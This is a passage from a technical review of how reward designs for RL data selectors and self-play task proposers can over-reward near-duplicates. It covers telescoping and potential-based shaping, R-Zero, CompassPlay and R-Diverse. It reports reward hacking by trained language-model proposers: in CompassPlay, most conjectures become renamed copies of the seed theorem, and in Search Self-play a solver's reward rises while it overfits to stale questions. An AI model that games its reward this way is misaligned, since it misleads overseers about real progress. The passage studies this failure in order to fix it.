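This happens because the intermediate scores cancel. If $U(S_t)$ is the score after $t$ picks, the rewards for $T$ picks add up to

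$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(U(S_{t+1})-U(S_t)\bigr)=U(S_T)-U(S_0).$$

A sum that collapses in this way is called telescoping. Fang and colleagues point out that the total reward then equals the improvement over the whole run. A selector that repeats examples earns only what those repeated examples add to the final score.

Rewards that telescope can still over-reward near-duplicates. When $R(S)$ is a sum of per-item scores, each item's score equals the difference $R(S \cup \{x\}) - R(S)$, so the differences telescope to the same sum, which counts near-duplicates too generously. Jha and colleagues' method avoids this because its final total comes from a model trained on the chosen clusters together.

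### The connection with potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing which policies are best. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

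The discount factor $\gamma$, a number up to 1, makes later rewards count for less. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that individual moves around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, but an agent cannot raise its total by going around again. The theorem's converse is that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of extra reward based on moves between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policies.

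A validation-gain reward fits this scheme when there is no discounting. Suppose the true reward is the final score $U(S_T)$, given after the last pick, and the potential of each earlier set is its current score. Every pick before the last then earns the change in score. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the potential must be zero in the final state, so the last pick earns $U(S_T) - U(S_{T-1})$, which is also the change in score. The selector therefore gets feedback after every pick, but the best policy is the same as if it were rewarded only for the final score.

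A per-item reward can change which policy is best because the selector keeps the points it accumulates. With a potential-based shaping reward, the agent would have to give those points back at the end. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that lacked the potential-based form.

### Where the cancellation breaks down

Many reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards, which prevents the intermediate scores from cancelling fully. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the total becomes

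$$\gamma^{T-1}U(S_T)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}U(S_t)-U(S_0).$$

The weights on the scores after the initial one add up to 1, so the selector maximises a weighted average of those scores. Jha and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$ in one of their algorithms. With three picks, the final score has 98% of the weight. With 200 picks it would have about 14%, and a selector could earn more reward by making fast early progress than by building the best final set.

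*Meta-Learning Transferable Active Learning Policies by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *Image Classification with Deep Reinforcement Active Learning* (2024) both reward accuracy gains and discount future rewards. A pick that leaves accuracy unchanged still earns zero, so discounting doesn't restore the full reward for duplicates, but it does let a selector earn a small net reward from temporary gains. If accuracy rises by 10 points and falls by 10 at the next step, a selector with $\gamma = 0.99$ earns a net 0.1 points.

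The opposite mistake is to use the discounted shaping formula but add up the rewards without discounting. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows that each step then earns an extra $(\gamma-1)\Phi(s')$. This extra reward is positive if the potential is minus the validation loss. With $\gamma = 0.99$, repeating an example without changing the loss earns 1% of the current loss. In the paper's navigation task, which lasts up to 324 steps, these extra rewards can add up to 3.24 times the largest potential.

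Sampling is a more serious weakness in the method of Jha and colleagues. Their hate-speech dataset, MetaHate, has about 1.05 million training texts, or 16,400 per cluster on average, and a sample of 64 is only 0.4% of such a cluster. Suppose one cluster consists of 64 different texts copied about 256 times each, while another has 16,400 different texts. With random samples of 64, the proxy model receives about 41 different texts from the first cluster and 64 from the second, so the two may earn similar rewards. But the final model trains on the full clusters, which contain 64 and 16,400 different texts.

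Jha and colleagues also tried a reward that needs less compute, based on the proxy model's loss on the selected training data. This reward also telescopes, but to a quantity that could favour repetition, since a model can easily reach a low training loss on near-identical texts. They found that validation loss was a better guide to final performance. However, in six configurations of one search method on app reviews, the training-loss reward gave higher accuracy than the validation-loss reward in four. The potential incentive to pick repeats caused no obvious collapse in those tests.

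### Mixed results with validation gains

The proxy models have 125 million or 600 million parameters, while the target model, which trains on the final selection, has 1.5 billion. A set that helps a small model may not help a larger one as much. Jha and colleagues report the target model's accuracy on four datasets: MetaHate, GooglePlay (app reviews), ANLI (logical relations between sentences) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions). Every row except the first shows accuracy after training on a selected 5% of the data.

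| Selection method | MetaHate | GooglePlay | ANLI | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 83.2 | 68.1 | 64.8 | 49.4 |
| Random | 72.6 | 58.3 | 54.2 | 40.9 |
| Highest loss | 84.0 | 21.9 | 57.4 | 37.3 |
| Lowest loss | 77.8 | 22.6 | 57.1 | 23.0 |
| DQN | 69.4 | 65.6 | 57.6 | 44.3 |
| PPO | 60.9 | 62.3 | 54.2 | 44.8 |
| PPO, warm start | 88.0 | 60.2 | 56.2 | 44.2 |
| CLIMB-Disc | 94.0 | 68.4 | 53.8 | 41.7 |

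DQN, a deep Q-network, estimates the future reward of each possible choice. The warm start trains PPO's reward predictor on the rewards of single clusters before main training. CLIMB-Disc is a search method rather than a learned policy. It predicts the scores of untried sets and tests the most promising ones.

The paper's own table contradicts its claim that all the reinforcement learning policies consistently beat the random and heuristic baselines. On MetaHate, only PPO with a warm start beat random selection. The other five policies did worse, including two versions with a bonus for trying new combinations of clusters. On ANLI, selecting the examples with the highest loss beat every policy except DQN. The claim holds for all six policies on MMLU.

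The warm start's large benefit on MetaHate also comes partly from switching proxy models. The 60.9% result without a warm start used the 600-million-parameter proxy, while the 88.0% result with one used the smaller proxy. The warm start raised accuracy from 60.9% to 73.1% with the larger proxy and from 45.9% to 88.0% with the smaller one. The paper gives one figure for each configuration and no measure of variation between runs, so it is hard to know how much of this is chance.

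Similarly, the best GooglePlay result, 68.4%, came from rewarding validation accuracy, which requires much more training of the proxy than rewarding validation loss. With the validation-loss reward, the same search method reached at most 65.6%. In another comparison, the result depended on the data budget: the DQN selectors beat random choice with one sixteenth or one eighth of the data, but not with one thirty-second.

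Selecting examples by loss failed badly on GooglePlay. Training on the highest-loss examples gave 21.9% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for a random selection and 20% for uniform guessing among the five labels. The lowest-loss examples did almost as badly, so noisy labels among the hard examples cannot be the whole explanation. Both rules may have chosen too narrow a set, perhaps with too few of the five labels.

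These results show that a proxy reward can predict training value poorly, but not that any selector chose duplicates. Jha and colleagues do not report how similar the chosen texts were. Their selectors could also have failed because of noise, an unrepresentative sample or differences between the proxy and target models.

### Learning progress

Training a proxy model after every choice is expensive. A cheaper approach is to measure how much the main model improves in an ordinary training step. (Some designs avoid even this measurement by comparing an example's gradient with one from validation data.) Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, used such learning-progress rewards to choose which task the next training batch should come from. Their simplest reward, prediction gain, is

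$$L(x,\theta)-L(x,\theta'),$$

the drop in loss on a batch $x$ when training on $x$ changes the model's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The approach sped up learning substantially, in some cases halving the time needed to reach a satisfactory level. *Task Selection Policies for Multitask Learning* (2019) notes that prediction gain was generally the best of the progress signals they tested.

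Prediction gains do not add up to the total drop in loss, because each one is measured on a different batch. Suppose that training on task A lowers its loss from 2 to 1 but raises task B's loss from 1 to 2, and training on B does the reverse. A selector that alternates between them earns a reward of 1 at every step, while the combined loss stays at 3. It receives a reward each time the model relearns a task but no penalty when the model forgets it.

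Graves and colleagues identify a related bias. Training on a sample tends to lower the loss on that sample, even if the loss on other samples rises. One of their alternatives therefore measures progress on a fresh sample from the same task. This guards poorly against redundancy if the task consists mostly of near-duplicates, because the fresh sample will probably be one too. Another takes the fresh sample from a randomly chosen task. In the example above, its average reward is zero, since the improvement on one task cancels the decline on the other, but the reward for any single step is noisier.

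*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) shows that it is safe to reward progress only on the chosen task if all tasks are equally important, training on one has no immediate effect on the others, and it doesn't change how much the model can gain later. Near-duplicate tasks violate the last two conditions. For example, practising one arithmetic template also improves the model on close variants, leaving less to learn from them. A selector that relies on past progress may keep favouring those variants until it measures the model's performance on them again.

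Some methods count only improvements as progress, or count the absolute size of any change so that the selector returns to tasks the model is forgetting. If accuracy on a task keeps moving between 60% and 70%, the signed changes add up to zero over each cycle, but counting only improvements gives 10 points per cycle and counting absolute changes gives 20. Under either rule, the selector can earn unlimited reward from material that the model repeatedly forgets and relearns.

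Pappalardo and colleagues asked a language model which tasks were likely to help with others and used the answers to adjust the selector's priorities. A task gets no credit for helping with tasks the learner has already solved, which should reduce the reward for some redundant practice. In tests on 256 goals in Craftax, a game environment, the adjustment helped most when the learner had a single target task, and less consistently when the aim was to improve on all 256.

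Learning progress can also work well across groups of similar examples. *Learning What Matters* (2025) describes a selector that favours the groups on which a model is improving. The selector nearly matched the performance of full-data training with 20% of the data and reduced total time from about 9 hours to 5.67 hours. It also beat rules that always chose the easiest, hardest or middling groups.

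Some rewards described as learning gains measure difficulty instead. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) rewards a category of problems according to the absolute advantage of the model's attempts, where an attempt's advantage is how much better or worse it scored than the average attempt at the same problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the normalised reward is

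$$2\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The reward is highest, at 1, for problems the model solves half the time, because these are expected to produce the largest updates. It falls to 0.6 at a success rate of 10% or 90%. But if the model guesses at unlearnable true-or-false questions, its success rate stays near 50%, and the selector can earn the maximum reward indefinitely by choosing copies of those questions.

### Improvement on a problem and improvement from it

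Actor-Curator, the system whose selection loop appeared earlier, aims to maximise the total improvement of a language model over training. This objective telescopes to final performance minus initial performance. The selector, however, learns from a separate credit for each chosen problem $x$:

$$u_x=p(x)\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\rho(y)\,A(y)\bigr].$$

Here $p(x)$ is the problem's weight in the evaluation, and the average is over solutions $y$ that the model writes before the update. $A(y)$ is the advantage of solution $y$, and $\rho(y)$ is its probability after the update divided by its probability before. The credit is positive if the update made better solutions more likely.

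This formula measures how much the model improved on problem $x$, which may differ from how much it improved because it trained on $x$. In an appendix, Gu and colleagues show that the two are equal if the model has separate parameters for each problem. Neural networks share parameters between problems, so training on one problem can also improve the model on another, especially if the two are near-duplicates.

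Suppose the pool contains ten versions of one problem, and the model solves each 40% of the time. Training on one version raises its success rate on all ten to 50%, and training on all ten raises it to 60%, which is twice the improvement. But the selector gets credit only for improvement on the problems it chose. It gets 10 points for choosing one version and 200 for choosing all ten (20 for each), so the credit is 20 times as large before Actor-Curator's correction for how likely each problem was to be chosen.

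The formula is meant for small updates, but making the updates smaller would not correct the misplaced credit, because the real improvement would shrink in the same proportion. The evaluation may add to the bias because its weights are spread over the pool. If each version counts as a separate problem, performance on that type of problem counts ten times.

Actor-Curator avoids one weakness of loss rewards. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the selector earns no reward for choosing that problem. The selector therefore stops earning reward from copies of a problem once the model has mastered it, and never earns any from impossible problems.

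Unreliable grading could still inflate the estimated improvement, because the program calculates it from the same attempts it uses to update the model. Suppose a grader marks answers at random. The update makes the answers marked correct more likely, which raises the estimate even though the model's expected score hasn't changed. Prediction gain has a similar bias. The proof that the estimate is unbiased treats the updated model as if it did not depend on the sampled attempts. The risk is lower for mathematics and logic puzzles, where software can check the answers reliably.

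The method worked well on most of the benchmarks Gu and colleagues tried. On ARC-1D, a set of pattern puzzles, a model with 3 billion parameters reached 36.4% accuracy, compared with 26.7% for uniform sampling and 27.9% for the best competing method. On AIME24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, it reached 30.0% against 23.3%, a difference of two problems. On MATH500, uniform sampling was better, at 83.0% against 81.0%. Each figure is the highest score in the first 100 training steps.

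One experiment by Gu and colleagues suggests that very strong selection can be harmful. Their selector normally chose 256 problems from 2,048 candidates. When they increased the number of candidates to 8,192, training became unstable, which they attribute to reduced exploration and overfitting. Concentrating on near-duplicates could cause the same symptoms, but so could other kinds of narrow selection, and they do not report a test with planted duplicates.

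### Data valuation with a shared reward

*Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning* (Yoon, Arık and Pfister, 2019) divides credit differently. The selector gives each example a probability of selection, then decides separately whether to include each one. A model trains on the chosen examples. If its validation loss is below the moving average of earlier losses, the selector becomes more likely to repeat all of its decisions from that round, including the decisions to leave examples out.

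This reward is calculated for the whole batch, so a batch full of repeats earns only what the repeats achieve together. It also discourages selecting mislabelled examples, because they tend to raise the validation loss. Yoon and colleagues report that in many settings their method found corrupted examples almost as well as if it had known in advance which they were. However, up to 2,000 examples share one reward, so the selector needs many rounds to work out which ones mattered.

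Another limitation is that the policy scores each example without seeing the others, so it gives identical copies the same probability $w$ and cannot learn to choose exactly one. With two copies, the chance of choosing exactly one is $2w(1-w)$, which is at most 50%. With 200 copies, the policy can avoid most of the redundancy by lowering $w$. At $w = 0.02$, it picks four copies on average and has a 98% chance of picking at least one.

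Low probabilities work well for random sampling but can mislead an engineer who uses them to rank the data, as Yoon and colleagues propose. All 200 copies would rank near the bottom, so a rule that kept only the highest-ranked examples would discard every copy, even if the scene they showed was important. Yoon and colleagues describe a similar flaw in leave-one-out valuation, which measures how much performance drops when one example is removed. If two examples are identical, removing either one changes little, so both appear almost worthless.

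## Agents that write training tasks and learn to repeat them

A proposer in self-play writes its own tasks, so it can always write another near-duplicate. It is also a language model trained with reinforcement learning, so experiments on proposers can show whether a trained policy learns to produce duplicates, which the BALD experiments could not show.

### How a proposer comes to repeat itself

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single language model plays both roles, writing coding tasks and then trying to solve them. Other systems use two copies of a model, one for each role. A typical round goes like this:

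1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks.
2. The solver attempts each task several times.
3. A checker marks the attempts.
4. The solver trains on the marked attempts, and the proposer trains on a reward calculated from them.

An ordinary program checks code and formal proofs. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics questions that have no answer key, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Its proposer trains for five steps against a frozen solver and then writes 8,000 questions. The solver trains on the ones of medium difficulty.

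Suppose the proposer writes task $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and earns a per-item reward $r(x)$. Its expected reward is an average, which cannot exceed the largest reward available:

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \ \le\ \max_x r(x).$$

A proposer that always writes its highest-reward task reaches this limit, so variety cannot increase its reward. In practice, the reward for that task falls as the solver gets better at it, and R-Zero also penalises the proposer for moving far from its starting model. Both effects slow the collapse onto one task, but neither rewards the proposer for writing a wider range of tasks.

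R-Zero's proposer also has no record of its earlier questions. Its prompt asks for a "brand-new" problem in the same words every time. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) varies the input instead. The proposer gets an answer from a list of 50,000 and uses a search engine to write a question with that answer. The mix of topics stayed balanced throughout training, but questions on different topics can still teach the same thing.

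### Rewards for a target solve rate

Most proposers earn reward for difficulty. According to *CompassPlay* (2026), a paper on proposer rewards, the Absolute Zero system pays $1-s$ for a task that the solver gets right in a share $s$ of its attempts, provided that some attempts succeed and some fail. R-Zero pays the most for questions on which the solver is evenly split:

$$r(x) = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

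Here $p$ is the share of the solver's ten answers that match the most common one. The reward is 1 if five answers match, 0.6 if three or seven do, and 0 if all ten do. Huang and colleagues justify the target with a lower bound on how much the solver could still improve on a question. The bound is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half.

The proposer earns these rewards separately for each question. If two questions differ only in their numbers, the solver will probably find them about equally hard, and the proposer will earn nearly the same amount for each. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that different questions can expose the same cause of error, so difficulty alone doesn't identify what the solver should practise.

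Their system, DiagEvo, keeps R-Zero's reward but adds another language model that compares failed and successful attempts and records why the failures happened. The proposer aims some of its questions at the recorded causes. Once the solver consistently answers questions about one cause, the proposer stops targeting it directly, even if it could still write new questions about it. With an 8-billion-parameter solver, DiagEvo averaged 72.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for R-Zero. DiagEvo also filters out questions with closely split votes, so the targeting may not account for all of the improvement.

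### Rewards for gradient alignment

CompassPlay rewards a task according to how much it should help the solver with a set of reference problems. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta)$ be the solver's loss on correct solutions to those problems, and $g(x)$ the gradient of its loss on a correct solution to task $x$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on $x$ changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g(x)$. To first order, the reference loss becomes

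$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g(x)) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g(x), g_{\text{ref}}\rangle,$$

where $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient of the reference loss and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The step therefore lowers the reference loss by about $\eta\langle g(x), g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$, and the program can estimate this without training on the task.

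The inner product also grows with the length of $g(x)$, so a task could score well by producing a large gradient in a mediocre direction. CompassPlay removes the lengths and uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$r(x) = \frac{\langle g(x), g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}.$$

The highest possible reward is 1. If the proposer submits the reference task itself and the solution is the same, then $g(x) = g_{\text{ref}}$ and the reward is exactly 1. A lightly edited copy has a gradient $g_{\text{ref}} + \delta$. If the length of $\delta$ is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the length of $g_{\text{ref}}$, with $\varepsilon$ below 1, the angle between the gradients is at most $\arcsin\varepsilon$, and so

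$$r(x) \ge \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}.$$

Even if the edit changes the gradient by 20%, the copy scores at least 0.98. A new task that teaches something related usually has a gradient that differs more, so it scores lower.

The first-order estimate also pays in full for repeats. Suppose the solver takes one step on $n$ copies of a task, adding up their gradients. With the next term of the expansion included, the reference loss falls by about

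$$n\eta\,\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle - \frac{n^2\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}Hg,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the reference loss. The second term usually reduces the benefit, and it grows with the square of the number of copies. The approximation drops this term, and with it the diminishing returns. The validation gains described earlier avoid the problem because each one starts where the last ended, as in potential-based shaping. CompassPlay measures every task in a batch from the same starting point, so the separate gains do not telescope.

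### Copied theorems in CompassPlay

CompassPlay tested the reward on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The proposer and solver were separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the solver's goal was to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible. In each iteration, the proposer saw a "seed", a theorem that the solver had already proved, and wrote a new conjecture based on it. The solver's proof of the seed supplied the reference gradient, so the seed in the proposer's prompt was itself a nearly perfect answer.

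Copying the seed was also a safe choice. A conjecture earned the alignment reward only if the solver proved it in some but not all of its eight attempts. The solver had already proved the seed at least once, while a new conjecture might be false or too hard.

The researchers counted a conjecture as a copy if its token overlap with the seed was above 0.8. This overlap is the number of distinct words and symbols in both texts divided by the number in either. By iteration 75, 96% of eligible conjectures were copies. Under a difficulty reward of $1-s$, the share of copies fell below 1% by iteration 40.

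They also checked for disguised copies, by standardising the names of theorems and variables before comparing each conjecture with its seed. The audit used conjectures from iteration 39 or 40:

| Proposer reward | Identical after standardising names | Overlap of at least 0.9 after standardising | Overlap above 0.8 before standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 77.5% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| Alignment × novelty | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
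| Difficulty | 0.3% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

More than three quarters of the conjectures under the alignment reward were the seed theorem with different names. This is direct evidence that a trained policy learned to produce duplicates because they earned more reward.

The middle row shows the fix, which multiplies the cosine by $1-J$, where $J$ is the token overlap with the seed. A copy with a cosine of 0.98 and an overlap of 0.9 now earns 0.098, while a conjecture with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4 earns 0.30. Copies stayed below 0.5% of eligible conjectures from iteration 60 to iteration 150. But renaming hid some copies. In the audit, the overlap test caught 1.5% before names were standardized and 4.5% afterwards, even with a stricter threshold.

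The novelty factor also compares each conjecture only with its own seed. If the proposer wrote twenty nearly identical conjectures that all differed from the seed, each could earn a high reward, and the copy rate would not show the repetition.

With the novelty factor, the solver proved 2,031 target theorems in 150 iterations, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. It reached 2,010 after 93 iterations, using 40% less computing time than under the difficulty reward. The researchers also tested each factor separately. The last column gives the average lead over the difficulty reward between iterations 15 and 115.

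| Proposer reward | Copies at iteration 115 | Extra theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty | 0% | −7.9 |
| Alignment × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Surprisingly, the proposer that mostly copied did no worse than the one with the difficulty reward. One likely reason is that the solver also attempted every unsolved target theorem in each iteration, so it could learn from real theorems regardless of what the proposer wrote. Each method was run only once, and a difference of 3 or even 21 theorems out of 3,323 could easily be chance. The difference in copying is much harder to attribute to chance. Rewarding novelty alone gave the worst result, so a proposer also needs some incentive to write useful tasks.

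In a separate coding experiment, the proposer could not copy the reference problems because its prompts did not include them. The reference was a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems, and the researchers used no novelty factor. Over three runs, average accuracy on coding benchmarks was 58.4% with the alignment reward and 56.9% with the difficulty reward. On mathematics, it was 50.4% and 47.7%, respectively. Calculating gradients takes time, however, and after equal computing time the alignment reward led by at most about one point. Even with the references hidden, two near-duplicate tasks can still both earn the full reward.

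A set-level reward would address this. The SOAR method trains a copy of the solver on a whole group of tasks and gives every task in the group the same reward, based on how much the copy improves on reference problems. CompassPlay rebuilt SOAR for comparison and found that it took a lot of compute, with 16 short training runs for each update of the proposer. The solver's coding accuracy also fell from 46.6% to 42.2%. But CompassPlay ran its version only once and departed from the original recipe in five ways, so SOAR itself may work better.

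### Charging for repeated wording

R-Zero has a cheaper way to discourage repetition. It uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short runs of words two texts share. The program computes the distance $1-\text{BLEU}$ between every pair of questions in a batch and groups questions with an average distance below 0.5. It then charges each question its cluster's share of the batch. For a question in cluster $C$ and a batch of size $B$, the reward is

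$$r(x) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - 2\left|p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{|C|}{B}\right).$$

Suppose a batch of 100 questions contains 40 versions of one question and 60 unrelated questions, and the solver's answers are evenly split on all of them. Each of the 40 versions receives a penalty of 0.40, which leaves a reward of 0.60, compared with a penalty of 0.01 and a reward of 0.99 for each unrelated question. The proposer therefore gets more reward for writing varied questions.

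The penalty on a repeat still leaves out the reward that the repeat takes away from the other versions. If the proposer replaces one of the varied questions with a 41st version, that version earns 0.59 but raises the penalty on each of the other 40 by 0.01, so the cluster's total reward rises by only 0.19. The training algorithm credits the new version with the full 0.59 because it uses each question's own reward. If the only varied questions the proposer can write are too easy or too hard, and earn about 0.5, it gains by adding versions until the cluster fills half the batch.

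The lower limit of zero on rewards can also leave the proposer with no signal about how to recover from collapse. If all 100 questions fall into one cluster, each receives a penalty of 1, which reduces its reward to zero. R-Zero's algorithm learns from differences between rewards, so it can't learn from a batch in which every reward is the same.

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same penalty to open-ended requests, such as asking for advice or a story. The proposer writes a request and a hint, and earns reward according to how much the hint lowers the probability that the solver gives to its own unaided answer, minus the cluster penalty and a penalty for long hints. The cluster penalty probably matters much more here than in R-Zero, because the hint rewards are small. They averaged only about 0.05 for the requests that the solver trained on, which came from the lower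 half of the range. A penalty of 0.40 would be about eight times that average.

The charge appears to help in R-Zero. Without it, the solver's average on mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.1% to 45.8%, and its average on general reasoning fell from 31.2% to 28.7%. A solver that trained on questions from an untrained proposer averaged 45.0% on mathematics, so without the charge, training the proposer may have achieved very little. (That comparison is approximate, because the paper gives two slightly different averages for the full method.)

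R-Zero's gains did not last, even with the repetition penalty. The solver with 4 billion parameters improved for three iterations and then got sharply worse, while the one with 0.6 billion peaked after the first. The solver's majority answers also became less accurate as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong answers explain the whole decline, because the smaller model began to decline when about 71% of its majority answers were correct, while the larger one kept improving until about 49% were. They suggest that a loss of diversity may also be responsible.

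### Rewording and repetition across batches

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tracked R-Zero's questions over five iterations and found that the penalty for repetition kept falling while other measures of repetition rose. They call this a "diversity illusion" and attribute it to two gaps in the penalty.

Word overlap misses questions that require the same reasoning but tell different stories. In one of their examples, a town has 10 houses in a row, and no two neighbouring houses may have the same colour, with three colours available. In another, a mayor assigns colours from a palette of 10 to 20 numbered houses under the same rule about neighbours. With $n$ houses and $k$ colours, the number of ways is

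$$k(k-1)^{n-1},$$

so a solver that knows this formula can answer both.

The penalty also doesn't depend on earlier batches. Li and colleagues give a set of questions that ask for the smallest number $n$ such that $n$, $n+1$ and $n+2$ are divisible by three given numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5. Versions with different numbers share most of their wording, so the penalty should be higher if they appear in the same batch. If the proposer writes one version per batch, each gets the minimum penalty. The proposer can also drop a template while the solver is good at it and return to it in a later iteration without a larger penalty.

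To measure repetition across iterations, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model, to compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. The share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. These figures are probably too high, because they told it to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt and to count as duplicates any two problems that use the same core method. Close matches also become more likely over time as the collection of earlier questions grows. But in their own system, the share fell from 59% to 53%, even though GPT-4o was also the judge and the collection also grew.

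That system, R-Diverse, keeps a memory of past questions and compares what it takes to solve them. A language model turns each question into a short Python program with generic variable names, and another model converts the program into a list of numbers, so that the computer can measure how similar two solutions are. If $m$ is the highest similarity to any past question and $a$ is the average similarity to all of them, the proposer pays

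$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\,m-0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\,a-0.25).$$

For example, a question with a closest match of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.35 receives a penalty of 0.25, half the largest difficulty reward in R-Diverse. R-Diverse adds this memory penalty to a within-batch repetition penalty, which now also compares programs instead of words.

The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for a solver with 4 billion parameters:

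| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before self-play | 42.6% |
| R-Zero, three iterations | 49.1% |
| R-Zero, five iterations | 42.9% |
| R-Diverse, five iterations | 52.6% |
| R-Diverse without the memory charge | 49.9% |
| R-Diverse without comparing solutions | 50.5% |

R-Zero lost almost all of its gains by the fifth iteration, while R-Diverse kept improving. Both of R-Diverse's changes to the repetition penalty contributed, which supports the view that hidden repetition was part of R-Zero's problem. R-Diverse also mixes old questions into the solver's training, up to a target of 30%, and accuracy fell to 51.2% without them. Some repetition therefore seems to help the solver retain what it has learned.

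Li and colleagues acknowledge that comparing programs may not work for tasks that are hard to express as code. This comparison would be difficult to apply to many requests in G-Zero, such as requests for stories or personal advice.

### A rising solver reward on stale questions

The solver's reward can overstate its progress when questions repeat. In Search Self-play, the proposer earns more when the solver fails, and a question is valid only if the solver can answer it using the documents the proposer found. When a batch has too few valid questions, the program can fill the gaps with earlier ones it has stored.

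An invalid question normally earns no reward. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues gave invalid questions a reward of −0.1 instead. The penalty pushed the proposer away from its current behaviour without steering it toward valid questions, so its output became more random and it produced even fewer valid questions, eventually almost none. The solver then trained repeatedly on a small, fixed store of old questions, and its reward rose because it was overfitting to them.

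The proposer had not learned to exploit duplicates in this case. Its reward fell towards −0.1 because of the penalty for invalid questions. But an engineer who watched only the solver's reward would have seen steady improvement while the supply of new questions ran out.

A similar pattern appeared when the solver trained against a fixed proposer. The solver's reward levelled off near 0.9, but its accuracy on two held-out question sets rose and then fell.

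Lu and colleagues also compared ways of filling incomplete batches. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.4% on seven benchmarks when batches contained only new questions, 44.4% when the program could reuse any earlier question, and 48.7% when the program emptied its store of earlier questions every ten steps.

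## Rewards and filters meant to prevent redundancy

R-Zero lowers a proposer's reward when its questions resemble one another. Some selectors that choose from a stored pool have used similar penalties, as well as rewards for variety, random picking, and filters that remove duplicates before selection. Most of these remedies depend on a measure of similarity, and they often fail because they measure the wrong kind of similarity or compare a candidate with the wrong examples.

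### Adding up distances

RL-Selector rewards images that lie far from others with the same label. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the feature maps of images $i$ and $j$, the program computes

$$E_i = \sum_j d_{ij}$$

over all images $j$ in the class. The reward for image $i$ is $E_i\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the policy's score for the image. At the end, the program keeps every image with a score of at least 0.5.

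The sum covers the whole class, not just the chosen images, so two copies can both earn a high reward. Suppose a class has ten images, each described by a single number. Eight images are at 0, and two copies of another image are at 10. Each copy is 10 away from eight images and 0 away from the other copy, so it scores 80. Each of the other images is 10 away from the two copies, so it scores 20. With a budget of two, the selector earns the most by taking both copies, which score 160 together. Taking one image from each location would represent the whole class but earn only 100.

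Limiting the sum to chosen images would not fix this. Suppose the selector can choose four images at any positions between 0 and 10, and its reward is the sum of the distances between them. Images at 0, 3, 7 and 10 give a reward of 34, but two identical images at 0 and two at 10 give 40. A copy's zero distance to its original lowers the reward only slightly if the copy is far from the other images. In a class of 500 images, one zero among 499 distances lowers an image's score by only about 0.2%.

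Like the data valuation policy of Yoon and colleagues, RL-Selector's policy gives exact copies the same score, so the program keeps both or drops both. This undermines Yang and colleagues' argument that dropping images does little harm, which relies on a lemma that assumes every dropped image is within ε of a kept one. In the ten-image example, each of the eight dropped images is at a distance of 10 from the nearest kept image.

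The rest of the reward is meant to keep the selection close to its target size, but the printed formula has the opposite effect. If the policy keeps a share $p$ of the images and the target is $s$, the extra term is

$$\frac{|p-s|}{s}\ \text{ below the target, and }\ \frac{|p-s|}{1-s}\ \text{ above it.}$$

The paper adds this term to the reward in the main text and in the pseudocode. With a 60% target, the policy would earn 0 for meeting the target and 1 for keeping everything. Keeping everything also maximises the distance reward, since distances are never negative. A policy that maximised the printed reward would therefore never drop an image. But the final selections are within one percentage point of their targets, so the program probably subtracts the term or enforces the target in another way.

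RL-Selector's results are better than these flaws might suggest. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Training on all the data gives 96.1%. The third column shows the best accuracy among nine other selection methods at each budget.

| Share kept | Random | Best other method | RL-Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.1% | 84.6% | 88.5% |
| 30% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.3% |
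| 40% | 92.7% | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| 60% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| 70% | 95.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| 80% | 95.6% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
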